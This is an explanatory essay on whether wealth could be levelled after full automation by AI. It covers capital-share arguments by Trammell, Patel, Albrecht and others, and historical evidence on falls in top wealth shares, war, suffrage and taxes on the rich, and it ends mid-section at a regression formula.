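# Whether capital could be levelled after advanced AI, and what past episodes of wealth levelling suggest

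## What levelling capital means and why advanced AI raises the question

Levelling is a large and lasting fall in the share of wealth that the richest people own, whatever the cause. Wars, revolutions and taxes have all contributed to past episodes. Economists have returned to the subject because of AI. If machines come to do most work, most income will go to the people who own them, and ownership of capital is far more unequal than pay.

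In December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set out the reasoning in an essay. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, predicted that without heavy redistribution nearly everything would eventually belong to whoever is richest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs. Full automation is a state of technology in which machines can do all economically valuable work without people; "advanced AI" means AI at or near that point. A year earlier another essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, had listed among the features of its default future "no transformative leveling of capital, either within or between countries". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can.)

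### Capital, wealth and how to measure inequality

Capital is everything productive other than human labour, such as machines, buildings, land, software and company shares. A person's wealth is the capital they own minus their debts. A top wealth share is the percentage of all private wealth that the richest 1% or 10% own. According to the World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality*, the richest 10% of adults worldwide own three quarters of all wealth and the richest 1% own 37%, while the poorest half own 2%. Income is less concentrated, with the top 10% receiving 53% of it and the bottom half 8%.

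The capital share is the part of national income that owners of capital receive as profits, rent and interest. The rest, the labour share, goes to people for their work. In rich countries the capital share has moved between 20% and 40% for as long as records exist, though Trammell and Patel note a recent figure as high as 44% for American business outside farming. Economists still argue over whether the measured fall in the labour share in recent decades is real or the result of changes in accounting.

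The Gini coefficient summarises a distribution as one number, from 0 (everybody has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If a tenth of the population owned everything in equal parts and the other nine tenths owned nothing, the Gini would be 0.9. The number depends on what is counted. The main estimates in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Income in the United States* count money income before tax and leave out benefits in kind. Counting income after tax gives different results, which are not always more reassuring. The Bureau's *Post-tax Income Inequality Rose From 2009 to 2024* (2025) reported that the ratio of post-tax incomes at the top to those at the bottom rose from 8.6 in 2009 to 9.9 in 2024.

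### Sharing income, sharing ownership, keeping ownership equal

People who call for redistribution after AI may have quite different goals, and a policy that achieves one can do nothing for the others.

The mildest aim is to tax income and redistribute the money. Rich countries already do this on a large scale. The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* estimates that taxes and transfers cut income gaps by more than 30% in Europe and in North America and Oceania. Ownership there remains extremely concentrated. The average member of Europe's richest tenth owns nearly 200 times as much as the average member of its poorer half, and in North America and Oceania the ratio is above 520. A universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, would take the same approach further. It could make everybody comfortable while the richest people's share of wealth kept rising.

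Redistributing ownership means transferring the assets themselves. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control over capital they would give citizens. Basic income ranks near the bottom because its recipients can influence firms only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. A public wealth fund, in which the state owns shares on its citizens' behalf, ranks slightly higher because the state votes as a shareholder and collects dividends even if the firm relocates. Universal basic capital goes further by giving citizens their own income-earning assets. Trammell and Ho also imagine an extreme case, more to illustrate the principle than as a plan, in which each citizen gets a switch that can shut down some piece of equipment. This would restore something like the power to strike.

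Owning capital is more secure than receiving a payment, because a later government can stop a payment more easily than it can take back property. Trammell and Ho don't treat this as decisive, because nearly every developed country already supports large groups whose labour the market values little, especially the elderly, and has kept doing so. Top wealth shares also may not reflect changes in who controls capital, because they cover only private wealth. If a state bought half the stock market out of general tax revenue, control of capital would change a great deal, but the top share might barely move.

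Keeping ownership equal permanently is far harder, because equal shares become unequal when people save at different rates. For example, two people start with the same fortune. One reinvests all the returns, and the other reinvests three fifths and spends the rest. After fifty years, the saver is 2.6 times as rich as the spender if capital earns 5% a year, and about 127 times as rich if it earns 30%. Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher than 5% in a fully automated economy, so they consider permanent measures, such as a progressive tax on capital or a rule that forces the rich to spend some minimum fraction of their wealth. In their analysis, a flat tax with the revenue paid out in equal sums would slow the concentration of ownership, but ownership would still become completely concentrated in the end.

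Levelling falls between these last two aims. Ownership has to change, and the change has to last, but nobody has to end up equal.

### Power, motive, and holding on to the result

The political feasibility of levelling capital depends on three conditions, all of them necessary. Somebody must have the power to act, such as a parliamentary majority, an army, an occupying government, or a crowd that soldiers will not fire on. They must have a motive strong enough to outweigh what they would lose from redistribution. And they must be able to collect the wealth and keep it, even though owners can hide assets, move them abroad or wait for a friendlier government. A legislature may want a wealth tax and have the votes for it, but still raise little if owners move their fortunes abroad before the tax is collected.

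Writers on advanced AI disagree about which test will be hardest to pass. Trammell and Patel think the motive for levelling will grow, because a society that no longer needs hard work has less reason to let people keep what they earn, and because people see inherited fortunes as less just than high wages. They are fairly hopeful that democracy can outlast the economic usefulness of workers, but much less hopeful about collecting a tax on something as mobile as capital. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi) takes nearly the opposite view in *Dos Capital*. He argues that, on a planetary scale, major powers that wanted to tax capital could impose controls and succeed, but that they would probably no longer answer to voters.

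### Why accumulation has raised wages so far

Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit until a war or some other shock resets it. Piketty gave two reasons, both of which Trammell and Patel accept. The rich save a larger share of their income, and they earn higher returns on their savings because a large fund can hire better managers and make investments that are closed to small savers.

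But unequal ownership of a thing produces unequal incomes only if the thing earns a large part of all income. Two firms grow 60–80% of America's carrots, but this barely affects the distribution of income because carrots are a tiny part of the economy. So the effect of unequal capital ownership on income inequality depends heavily on whether capital's share of income rises or falls as the rich accumulate more capital.

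They argue that Piketty was wrong about the past on this point, because capital and labour have been complements, meaning that each becomes more useful when there is more of the other. Since people have only two hands, a third hammer adds less than the first two. As hammers accumulate, each one earns its owner less, and workers earn more because hands are now scarce. Anyone who saves and invests raises their own income but slightly lowers the return for every other owner of capital. If the return falls fast enough, owners as a group end up with less. The essay compares them to the owners of oases in a desert. Each owner gains by digging another well, but once they have dug enough wells to turn the desert into a swamp, water is so cheap that their combined income has fallen and everyone who drinks has gained.

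How fast the return falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between machines and workers when their relative cost changes. In an example from Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment relative to labour. That is an elasticity of 2. Call the elasticity σ, the amount of capital K and the amount of labour L. If σ is constant, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to

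(K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative and capital's share of income falls as capital accumulates, whereas a σ above 1 makes the exponent positive and the share rises. For example, if the capital share starts at 35% and capital per worker doubles, the share falls to 21% when σ is 0.5 and rises to 43% when σ is 2.

The evidence that σ has been below 1 is good. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour. That finding is very robust, at least for the United States. They add that inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour, which would be an odd priority if labour were not the bottleneck. And if machines could have replaced workers all along, accumulating capital would have been enough to keep economies growing, and each technical advance could have permanently raised the growth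 rate. Instead, the most advanced economies have grown at a fairly steady pace for centuries. Piketty's contrary evidence was that mid-twentieth-century Britain and France had both unusually little capital and an unusually low capital share. The essay offers several explanations for this, including the heavy regulation of capital at the time.

### What full automation would change

This self-correction depends on labour being scarce. Once robots can run, repair and build other robots, an extra machine no longer needs an extra worker. The return on machines then holds up as their number grows, and the share of income that goes to their owners rises towards 100%. The argument holds even if some jobs remain, provided that each product has a machine-made version close enough to the human-made one that buyers don't shift their spending to the human-made version as the machine-made one becomes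 plentiful.

Income inequality would then depend on who owns what. For the United States, Trammell and Patel give a Gini of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. (They first used 0.83 for wealth, from a bank's report that has since gone offline, so the second decimal place is not very reliable.) About a quarter of Americans have zero or negative net wealth. If everyone's wealth consisted of shares in a single fund that owned all the country's capital, the income Gini would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75 as capital's share of income approached 100%.

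Trammell and Patel expect worse, because rich and poor own different things. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which play no part in making chips, robots or electricity. Companies make those things, and the Gini for publicly traded shares is over 0.9. Nobody seems to have estimated that figure directly, but Trammell and Patel worked it out from group totals: of the shares that American households hold, the richest 1% own 54%, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6% and the bottom half own 1%. Even if everyone within each group owned the same amount, the Gini would already be 0.9. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

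As an illustration, suppose the richest tenth receive 30% of all labour income and 70% of all capital income. Their share of total income is then 30% plus 0.4 times capital's share.

| Capital share | Top tenth's share of all income | Everyone else's share |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 44% | 56% |
| 70% | 58% | 42% |
| 90% | 66% | 34% |

In this example, the top tenth's share of all income rises from 44% to 66% even though ownership doesn't change. If capital income were as concentrated as American share ownership, with 93% going to the top tenth, the figure in the last row would be 87%. A weak form of the effect is already visible. Equitable Growth's *U.S. income data for 2024* pointed out that the top tenth of American households own so much of the country's income-earning assets that their share of income can rise even while other people's wages are rising.

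If ownership shares stayed fixed, inequality would be milder than Trammell and Patel expect. They think the gap would keep widening because high savers would pull away from low savers and large investors would keep finding better deals. They point to private companies, which most people cannot buy into and whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell has since played down this barrier, telling Patel in a June 2026 interview that buying a slice of the whole economy is "already not that hard" and that the leading AI companies would probably sell shares to the public before long. This doesn't affect the argument about saving, which doesn't depend on private companies.

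### Would the capital share really approach 100%?

The economist Brian Albrecht agrees that AI could raise capital's share of income, but objects to the claim that labour's share would fall to nothing. He argues that this happens only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital grows without bound. For capital to grow without bound, the return on a new machine must stay above depreciation plus the return savers require for waiting, no matter how many machines already exist. Fast progress raises this threshold because it makes last year's hardware obsolete. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, every new machine must yield more than 33% a year, forever. Otherwise accumulation eventually stops and the capital share settles at a level such as 60%, 70% or 80%.

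TheZvi thinks it makes little sense to ask how easily machines substitute for labour, because the essay assumes they have fully replaced it. That is a fair reading of the premise, but it doesn't show that the premise will come true, and Albrecht is right that a long time could pass first. The depreciation argument also has a gap. This year's machine loses value largely because next year's does more for the same money, so the capacity of the whole stock can keep growing while its owners write off 30% a year.

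But the dispute matters less for levelling than it seems, because at a capital share of 70%, well inside Albrecht's range, the top tenth in the example above already take 58% of all income.

A harder objection is that the effect of full automation on the capital share depends on what people want to buy, and Trammell conceded in Patel's interview that this effect is ambiguous. People want some goods, such as a ballet, from a human being. If machines make everything else abundant and people quickly have enough of it, the value of each unit can fall faster than the quantity rises, and spending shifts to the goods people want from humans. Something similar has happened with computing, where the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on them has shrunk.

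Alex Imas, who heads AGI economics at Google DeepMind, thinks the human part could be large, and would include doctors who deliver diagnoses as well as performers. In one of Imas's experiments, people paid much more for a unique art print by a person than for one by an AI, but the premium fell sharply when there were 500 copies. Ben Thompson similarly argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that people will keep paying for human writing because communities form around it.

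Trammell's central forecast is still that the capital share will rise. In his example, a Mongolian economist of the distant past might have predicted that automation would soon give people enough yurts and yogurt, and that they would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, the range of machine-made things kept expanding and singers remained a negligible expense. Trammell also argues that a few rich people who never tire of accumulating would save the most, so in the long run their tastes would determine the pattern of spending. Imas answers that rich people have usually wanted admiration, and have built libraries to get it. Neither has the data to settle this, and Imas acknowledges that economists don't know how much more people would pay to keep a human involved in each job.

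### Would people still own the capital?

TheZvi accepts Trammell and Patel's logic but not the scenario they describe. Their essay assumes that humans survive, stay in charge, own the capital instead of AI systems, and can invest sensibly while outmatched by machines. It also assumes that courts keep respecting property claims of any size. Under those assumptions, rising inequality follows as "basic math". But if AI systems can own property, they will earn the best returns and end up with most of it. If property rights give way, today's shareholdings will be a poor guide to who controls the machines.

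This seriously challenges forecasts about heirs who own galaxies. It applies less to the nearer period, when AI has taken over much work but governments still function and humans still hold the shares. It also supports the emphasis on power rather than accounting, because property lasts only as long as somebody enforces it, and whoever can enforce it can also redistribute it.

### A smaller share of a larger economy

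The remaining objection is that workers may be no worse off even if labour's share of income collapses. Labour income is national income multiplied by the labour share, so a large enough economy can make up for a small share. The economist Alex Tabarrok calculated examples of this in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* in September 2026. Suppose that without AI, income per person grows 2% a year and labour gets 60% of all income. If AI raises growth to 5%, the economy is about 34% larger after ten years than it would have been, and the labour share can fall to about 45% before workers as a group lose anything. With 10% growth, it can fall to 28%.

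Tabarrok then runs three scenarios, ten years out.

| Scenario | Annual growth | Labour share | Transfer needed to keep workers whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces few tasks | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP |
| AI also creates new human tasks | 4.1% | 51.4% | none |
| AI displaces three quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP |

In the bottom row, labour gets less than a quarter of national income, yet 5.3% of GDP would make up the loss, less than American payroll taxes already raise. The bad case combines weak growth with a steep fall in the labour share. Similar arithmetic applies to government revenue. In a model by the think tank ITIF (2026), which starts from an American labour share of 57%, the share would have to fall sharply before tax receipts dropped below today's level.

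These are totals, and Tabarrok says that particular occupations could still lose heavily even if the total holds up. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, models how large those losses could be. In its extreme scenario for 2030, the economy is 32% larger than it would be without AI and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%, so labour's total income is about the same as it would be without AI. Yet wages in office and professional work are 11.5% lower than they would have been, wages in all other work are 34% higher, and nearly one in five office and professional workers has no job. Tabarrok's own comparison of 40% unemployment with a three-day week, in Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026), has the same difficulty. The two amount to the same quantity of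 work, but with 40% unemployment, two workers in five have no pay.

If growth is that fast, hardship becomes a weaker motive for levelling, because a modest tax would keep people from losing out. But in the scenario with 10% growth, owners of capital receive 77% of national income before any transfer, and a transfer of 5.3% of GDP does little to change who owns the capital. TheZvi would happily live on ten million dollars a year while other people own galaxies, and sees no injustice in that, but thinks people are often right to fear great fortunes, because wealth on that scale soon becomes power.

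## Long-run records of who owned wealth

Historians estimate top wealth shares back to the late nineteenth century from wealth tax returns, income tax returns, household surveys and the lists of assets that executors draw up after a death. Tax offices have kept these lists for more than a century, and for most people they are the only complete record of what they owned. In all the estimates, the richest 1% in Western countries lost about half their share of wealth or more between the First World War and 1980. Historians disagree about the cause. The cause matters for levelling after advanced AI because some of the proposed causes worked only while employers needed workers.

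### How historians estimate top shares

Britain introduced a single Estate Duty in 1894. *Top wealth shares in the UK over more than a century* (Alvaredo, Atkinson and Morelli, 2018) uses returns from that duty and later inheritance taxes to estimate top wealth shares from 1895 to 2013. The people who die in a given year don't represent the living, mainly because they are older. The estate multiplier method corrects for this by giving more weight to estates from groups with lower death rates. If one man in fifty of a certain age dies in a year, each estate left by a man of that age counts fifty times. In 1968 the British multiplier was below 4 for men of 85 and over and about 1,100 for men under 25, so the estimate could include about a thousand fortunes that didn't exist because one rich young man had died.

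In practice the correction changes little, since the top 1%'s share of British estates and its share of living people's wealth moved almost one for one between 1911 and 2005. Missing property is a bigger worry. In 2005–06 the statistics covered the estates of 273,043 of the 577,113 adults who died, and researchers have to estimate what the rest owned. Rich people also give property away before they die, put it in trusts or hide it abroad. Alvaredo and colleagues tested how much this could matter for 2008–10, when they estimated the top 1%'s share at 20.6%. Adding a third of all lifetime gifts raised it to 22.1%, and adding a plausible amount of offshore wealth raised it to 22.7%. Both figures are still far below the 1950 level.

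Annual wealth taxes give a more direct view because they record the wealth of living people. Germany has such records for a century, and *Wealth and its Distribution in Germany, 1895-2018* (Albers, Bartels and Schularick, 2022) relies on them up to 1989. But only 2% to 14% of German taxpayers had to file, so figures for total wealth have to come from other sources. Official valuations can also lag far behind the market. Germany last fully assessed real estate in 1964. In 1995 its constitutional court ruled it unconstitutional to treat different kinds of wealth so unequally, and the government suspended the tax instead of fixing it. Sweden stopped collecting individual wealth statistics after 2007 because it had repealed its wealth tax (Lundberg and Waldenström, 2016, *Wealth Inequality in Sweden*). A state that stops taxing wealth may also lose track of who owns it, which would make a later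 levy harder to collect.

Where there is no wealth tax, researchers can estimate wealth from investment income, a method called capitalisation. Its weak point is the assumed return. Somebody who reports 50,000 dollars of interest must own 2.5 million dollars if the return is 2%, but only 1 million if it is 5%. When Lundberg and Waldenström (2018) compared capitalised estimates with Swedish registers, the fit varied greatly by type of asset. Rich people also tend to earn higher returns. British figures for 2008–10 imply a return, excluding housing, of 5.6% for the top 1% and 4.6% for the top 10%, so applying one average rate to everybody makes the richest look richer than they are.

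Much of the dispute over wealth concentration in the United States concerns how much longer the rich live than other people. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who estimate wealth from the income it produces, put the top 1%'s share at about 40%, while an earlier estate-based series by Wojciech Kopczuk and Saez put it at about 20%. Saez and Zucman argue that estates understate the recent rise because the longevity gap between rich Americans and others has widened. Around 1980, men aged 65 to 79 in the top 1% died at 90% of the average rate for their age, and by 2004–08 at 60%. This argument is partly convincing, but the effect is probably too small to close a gap of twenty points. The estate method multiplies the wealth of the dead to estimate that of the living, and in Britain, raising the multipliers for the top 1% by half would add 5.8 points to their share. Critics such as Matthew Smith,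 Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick also estimate wealth from income, but they let returns differ between rich and poor and find a smaller rise than Saez and Zucman do.

Surveys cover ordinary households well but the very rich badly. In one German survey, the threshold for the richest 0.01% of households in 2018 was 5 million euros, whereas a business magazine's list of large fortunes implied more than 100 million. Albers and colleagues therefore add the fortunes on the list to the top of the survey's wealth distribution. But the journalists who compile such lists rarely publish their methods and often miss debts. One comparison with the tax files of dead Americans found that the Forbes list had overstated their net worth by about 50%.

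Estimates also depend on whether researchers count claims to state pensions and other social insurance as wealth. Counting them lowers the top 1%'s share today from about 20% to 10% in Sweden and from 35% to 20% in the United States, according to *Wealth and History* (Waldenström, 2021). Including these claims is reasonable for judging how secure people are in old age, but less so for judging power, because nobody can sell a state pension or use it to vote at a shareholders' meeting. Alvaredo and colleagues leave pension rights out for roughly this reason.

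### The size and timing of the falls

In Britain the top 1% owned around 70% of all wealth from 1895 to 1914. By 1980 they owned some 16%, and in 2012 about 20% (or as much as 23.6%, depending on how one estimates total wealth). Most of the fall came in peacetime. The top 1%'s share of estates dropped by 48.7 percentage points between 1914 and 1979, and only 10.5 of those points came in the war years. War may still have sped up the fall somewhat, since by a rough count the share fell by about a point a year during the wars and by 0.7 points a year in peacetime.

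The richest 1%'s share of wealth followed a similar path in France, Sweden and the United States. Waldenström estimates that in Western countries it fell from 50–70% around 1910 to 20–30% in the 1970s. It has stayed low in Europe since then, but on the highest estimates it has risen back to almost 40% in the United States. Sweden's top 1% owned 18–22% of wealth in the decades after 1970, or 22–26% including an estimate of wealth hidden offshore.

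The top 1%'s share of wealth fell more abruptly in Germany. Albers, Bartels and Schularick (2026), in *Wealth and its Distribution in Germany, 1895–2021*, find that it went from close to 50% in 1895 to 26% at the end of their series, with nearly all of the decline between 1914 and 1952. The earlier version of the study separates the causes of the decline by taking the distribution of wealth at one date, applying a single event to it, such as a fall in share prices, and recalculating the top share.

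| Period | Fall in the top 1%'s share | Largest causes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1913–1927 | 4.4 points | Changes in asset prices and hyperinflation 2.4 |
| 1927–1934 | 7.4 points | Falling asset prices 4.9, bankruptcies 2.2 |
| 1934–1952 | 10.7 points | Post-war wealth levies 3.0, bombing 2.2, persecution of German Jews 1.0, wartime taxes 1.0, dismantling of factories 0.8 |

These figures capture only immediate effects, so they leave out any later effects of a levy that discouraged investment for years. The biggest single item is the fall in asset prices during the Great Depression, when German share prices halved. Many fortunes shrank although their owners kept the same factories. A crash in AI companies' share prices could likewise reduce the proportion of wealth held by the richest without changing who controls the machines.

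### Scheidel's four causes

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel surveys inequality from the Stone Age to the present. He argues that only four kinds of violent shock have reduced it substantially: mass-mobilisation war (in which a large part of the population serves as soldiers), revolutions that transform a society, the collapse of states, and deadly plagues.

War, revolution, state collapse and plague reduce inequality in different ways. As Scheidel explained in *Stanford historian uncovers a grim correlation between violence and inequality* (Stanford News), governments fighting the Second World War raised taxes enormously and intervened in the economy in ways that benefited workers at the expense of the top 1%. Communist revolutions, such as those in Russia and China, took property outright. When a state collapses, everybody becomes poorer, but the rich have more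 to lose because the state had protected and favoured them. A plague kills workers but leaves fields and buildings intact, so labour becomes scarce and wages rise.

The Black Death of the fourteenth century is his best example of a plague levelling wealth. The economic historian Guido Alfani has studied it using Italian property-tax registers that go back far enough to compare wealth before and after. The richest tenth lost between 15% and 20% of all wealth and did not regain their earlier share until the second half of the seventeenth century. Survivors earned more and could afford to buy land, and a lot of land was for sale, partly because inheritance customs split large estates among several heirs.

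But later plagues did not have the same effect. An epidemic in 1629–30 killed about a third of the people in northern Italy, and wealth there did not become more equal. Alfani argues that rich families had adapted. Many had put their property in entails, which legally barred heirs from dividing or selling an estate, so a fortune could survive the deaths of most of the family. Mass death seems to have levelled wealth only where the law allowed large estates to break up. The wage effect also depended on scarce labour, and full automation would make substitutes for labour abundant.

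The Great Depression also fits Scheidel's theory poorly. It accounts for about a third of the total fall in Germany's wealth concentration between 1913 and 1952, but it is not one of his four causes of levelling.

Inequality has also fallen in peacetime. In a review of the book, the economist Roberto Iacono cites research showing that inequality fell in Finland between 1850 and 1900 and in Norway between 1892 and 1914. He describes the Finnish case as free of both war and disaster, but a famine in the 1860s killed a substantial part of Finland's population. Both falls were smaller than the one across Europe after 1914.

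Sweden is the stronger counterexample, because its wealth concentration fell a lot and it fought in neither world war. Roine and Waldenström (2007), in *Wealth Concentration over the Path of Development*, track Swedish wealth from 1873 and find little change in concentration during early industrialisation. From the 1910s to about 1950, the top 1% lost wealth share to the next 9%, mainly because people with high incomes but little previous wealth were saving. After 1950, the top tenth lost share to everybody else as ordinary families bought homes, often with subsidised loans. Concentration stopped falling around 1980.

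Sweden had introduced a progressive income tax in 1903 and a wealth tax in 1911, and had extended the vote to all men in 1907 and to women in 1921. Roine and Waldenström doubt that any of these reforms directly caused the first phase. They think economic growth was the main driver, helped by more equal incomes, progressive taxes and the housing loans, though they lack the data to test this properly. Sweden also had a shock of its own, a stock-market crash in 1932 that hit large fortunes hard.

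Scheidel argues that war mobilisation prepared the way for high taxes and the welfare state, even in neutral Sweden, where he cites the Social Democrats' budget proposals of 1947–48 as an example. This is plausible, because governments borrow ideas from their neighbours and Sweden had to prepare for a war it might not escape. But if peacetime levelling in a neutral country counts as an effect of war, almost nothing that happened in Europe between 1914 and 1980 could count against his thesis. The safer conclusion is that violent shocks have produced the fastest falls in wealth concentration, but that a country can achieve most of the same levelling without fighting a war itself, as Sweden did, at least in a period when other countries were fighting.

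### Losses at the top or growth below

The dispute over the twentieth century is partly about how much of the fall in the top share of wealth came from losses at the top and how much from growth in everybody else's wealth. Suppose a country has 100 units of wealth, the top 1% own 60 of them, and a war or a tax takes 30 from them. If everybody else still has 40, the top share falls from 60% to 43% (30 out of 70). If everybody else's wealth grows from 40 to 100, it falls to 23% (30 out of 130).

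Losses at the top explain 17 points of that 37-point fall if we count them first, and the growth of other people's wealth explains the other 20. If we count the growth first, it lowers the top share from 60% to 37.5%, which leaves only 14 points for the losses. Neither order is more correct. We could also compare what the rich ended up with to what they would otherwise have had. If their wealth had grown as fast as everybody else's, they would have ended up with 150 instead of 30, a shortfall of 120.

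Piketty emphasises what happened to the rich. Wars and financial crises destroyed or devalued large fortunes, and progressive taxes and regulation then kept new ones from growing. Piketty and the historians Gilles Postel-Vinay and Jean-Laurent Rosenthal found in French estate records that outside shocks drove most of the decline in France. Piketty has since put more weight on politics. In Chicago Booth Review's *Thomas Piketty on Creating a More Equal Society* (2022), he attributed two centuries of movement towards equality to political mobilisation, social struggles and revolutions.

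Waldenström emphasises everybody else. Around 1900 most wealth consisted of farms and businesses, which mainly belonged to the rich. Housing and pension funds have since grown from about a quarter of private wealth to about three quarters, and ordinary people own much of both. The Independent Institute's review of Waldenström's book *Richer and More Equal* gives the growth in wealth from 1910 to 2010:

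| Country | Wealth of the top 1% | Wealth of the bottom 90% |
|---|---|---|
| France | 3 times as large | 24 times as large |
| Sweden | 8 times | 54 times |
| United States | 16 times | 26 times |
| Britain | little changed | 80 times |

Waldenström also thinks that Piketty overstated how much capital Europe had to lose. New estimates put Britain's private wealth before 1914 at about four and a half years of national income instead of seven. One reason is that the older figure for the nineteenth century counted wealth in southern Ireland but left out the income earned there. Waldenström accepts that wars and taxes cut many large fortunes, but considers this less important than the spread of home ownership and pensions. He adds that high taxes on wages made it harder for ordinary people to save.

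Germany's private wealth fell from 500% of national income around 1900 to 200% after the world wars and the Depression, then reached 600% by 2018. The top 1%'s share of wealth never returned to its old level. Destruction alone can't explain the lasting fall in that share, because the destroyed capital was eventually replaced. This partly supports Piketty's view that taxes kept the old fortunes from growing back, but the other possible explanation is that much of the new capital belonged to other people from the start.

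But the slow growth of the largest fortunes also needs explaining. Across six countries, wealth per adult grew 2.2% a year among the bottom 90% between 1910 and 1950 and 0.2% a year among the top 1%, according to the same Independent Institute review. Over the forty years, that was a rise of about 140% for the bottom 90% and 8% for the top 1%. If the top 1% had kept pace, there would have been no levelling, however many workers bought homes.

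Britain is the clearest example, and it fits Waldenström's account less well than the table suggests. Alvaredo and colleagues find that average wealth per adult, adjusted for inflation, was little higher in 1980 than in 1920. Suppose the top 1% owned about 57% of wealth in 1920, which is their share of estates in 1914 minus the fall during both wars. By 1980 their share had fallen to 16%, while everyone else's had risen from 43% to 84%. The wealth of the top 1% therefore fell by about 70% in real terms. Their fortunes recovered only after 1980, when average wealth tripled, which is why the table shows little change over the century. These figures leave out private pensions, but pension funds grew large mainly towards the end of the period.

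British housing shows how closely the two explanations are linked. The share of households in England and Wales that owned their home rose from 23% in 1918 to 58% in 1981, while private landlords' share of housing fell from 76% to 11% and social housing grew from 1% to 31%. Alvaredo and colleagues count this shift as a cause of levelling, since many landlords belonged to the top 1%. Yet a landlord who sells a house at a fair price is no poorer, so the shift could have reduced top fortunes only if something else lowered the price of rented houses or took the proceeds. The obvious candidates are rent control and death duties, whose top rate was 85% in 1970.

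So it takes both explanations to account for the British record, at least. In neither do the poorest gain much. The bottom half own about 2% of wealth in the United States and 4% in Europe, by Piketty's figures, and most of what the top 1% lost went to people between them and the bottom half.

### What top shares can't show about causes

The share of wealth held by the richest can change without anyone gaining or losing property. In the German study, the deaths of 1.9 million soldiers in the First World War lowered the top 1%'s share by half a percentage point, because fewer households overall meant fewer in the top 1%. Unification with East Germany raised the share by about two points because it added poorer households to the count.

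The larger problem is that the possible causes of levelling overlapped in time. Between 1910 and 1950 most Western countries fought or prepared for wars, extended the vote, raised taxes, went through the Depression and expanded schooling. Germany had a hyperinflation, a dictatorship and two defeats, yet its top wealth share followed much the same path as other countries'. Waldenström takes such similarities, and especially the experience of countries that stayed out of the wars, as evidence that wars and taxes were not decisive. Albers and colleagues argue instead that even very different countries went through related shocks, because the Depression lowered share prices everywhere and governments responded to war in similar ways. Both readings fit the data, and another top-share series from Europe would probably not decide between them. A better test would compare otherwise similar countries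 that differed in one respect, such as whether they mobilised for war.

### Why workers' savings depended on wages

Waldenström's explanation is the more hopeful one because it suggests that wealth can become more equal without war or confiscation. But the process he describes is also the one that full automation threatens most directly. People with no capital can build it up only by saving from what they earn or receive, which for most people in the twentieth century meant wages. In a more recent note, Waldenström says that democracy, education, higher wages and new financial institutions allowed millions of workers to save and invest. In the United States, wealth grew 3.4% a year between 1890 and 2010, and saving accounted for 2.9 percentage points of that growth.

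The order of events in Sweden fits this. Well-paid people without much wealth began to save first, and the rest of the population followed as incomes rose. In Germany, the poorer half of the population received over 30% of national income in the 1960s but under 25% by the 1980s, which Albers and colleagues say limited its ability to save. Its share of wealth then fell from 5% in 1993 to under 3% in 2018. This was also because poorer Germans kept most of their money in deposits and life insurance, and so missed the boom in house and business values.

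Rising asset prices can spread wealth without much new saving, but only if ordinary people already own the assets that gain value. Davies, Lluberas and Waldenström (2024) find that gains in housing and pensions have offset some of the effect of rising financial assets on wealth inequality in recent decades. Automation might benefit pension funds more than homeowners, because pension funds own shares in the companies that make chips and robots, while houses play no part in making them.

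Even if wages don't collapse, automation could make it harder for workers to gain a share of the country's capital by saving. Suppose a worker earns 40,000 dollars a year and saves a tenth of it, before and after automation. If the country's capital stays the same size, the 4,000 dollars buys the same fraction of it every year. If the capital grows tenfold while the wage stays the same, the same savings buy a tenth of that fraction. The worker is no poorer than before, but can no longer catch up with the people who already own capital.

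## Statistical comparisons of war, suffrage and taxes on the rich

Most Western countries gave all men the vote within a few decades of fighting their largest wars, so one country's history can't show which of the two led its government to tax the rich. Comparing many countries helps, because some had universal male suffrage long before they mobilised for a big war and others stayed out of the big wars. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage used this variation to study top inheritance tax rates in 19 countries between 1816 and 2000. They wanted to know why rates high enough to affect wealth inequality came much later than inheritance taxes themselves, which are often very old.

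They found little evidence that extending the vote led to heavy taxes on inherited wealth, but very strong evidence that mass mobilisation for war did. *The Conscription of Wealth* (Russell Sage Foundation), their related work on income taxes, counts a war as mass mobilisation if at least 2% of the population serves in the military.

### Separating war from everything else

Scheve and Stasavage use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in tax rates in countries that mobilised for war with the change over the same years in countries that didn't. The First World War is the clearest example. *Taxation as Compensation*, Daniel Hemel's review of their 2016 book, reports that the average top income tax rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920 in mobilising countries, and from 10% to 17% in the others. If the rate in mobilising countries would otherwise have risen by the same 7 points,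 the war accounts for the other 52 points of their 59-point rise.

A regression extends this comparison to many countries and periods. Scheve and Stasavage (2015), in *Taxing the Rich*, apply one to income taxes in 20 countries:

T(i,t) = a + β₁D(i,t−1) + β₂W(i,t−1) + γX(i,t−1) + c(i) + p(t) + error

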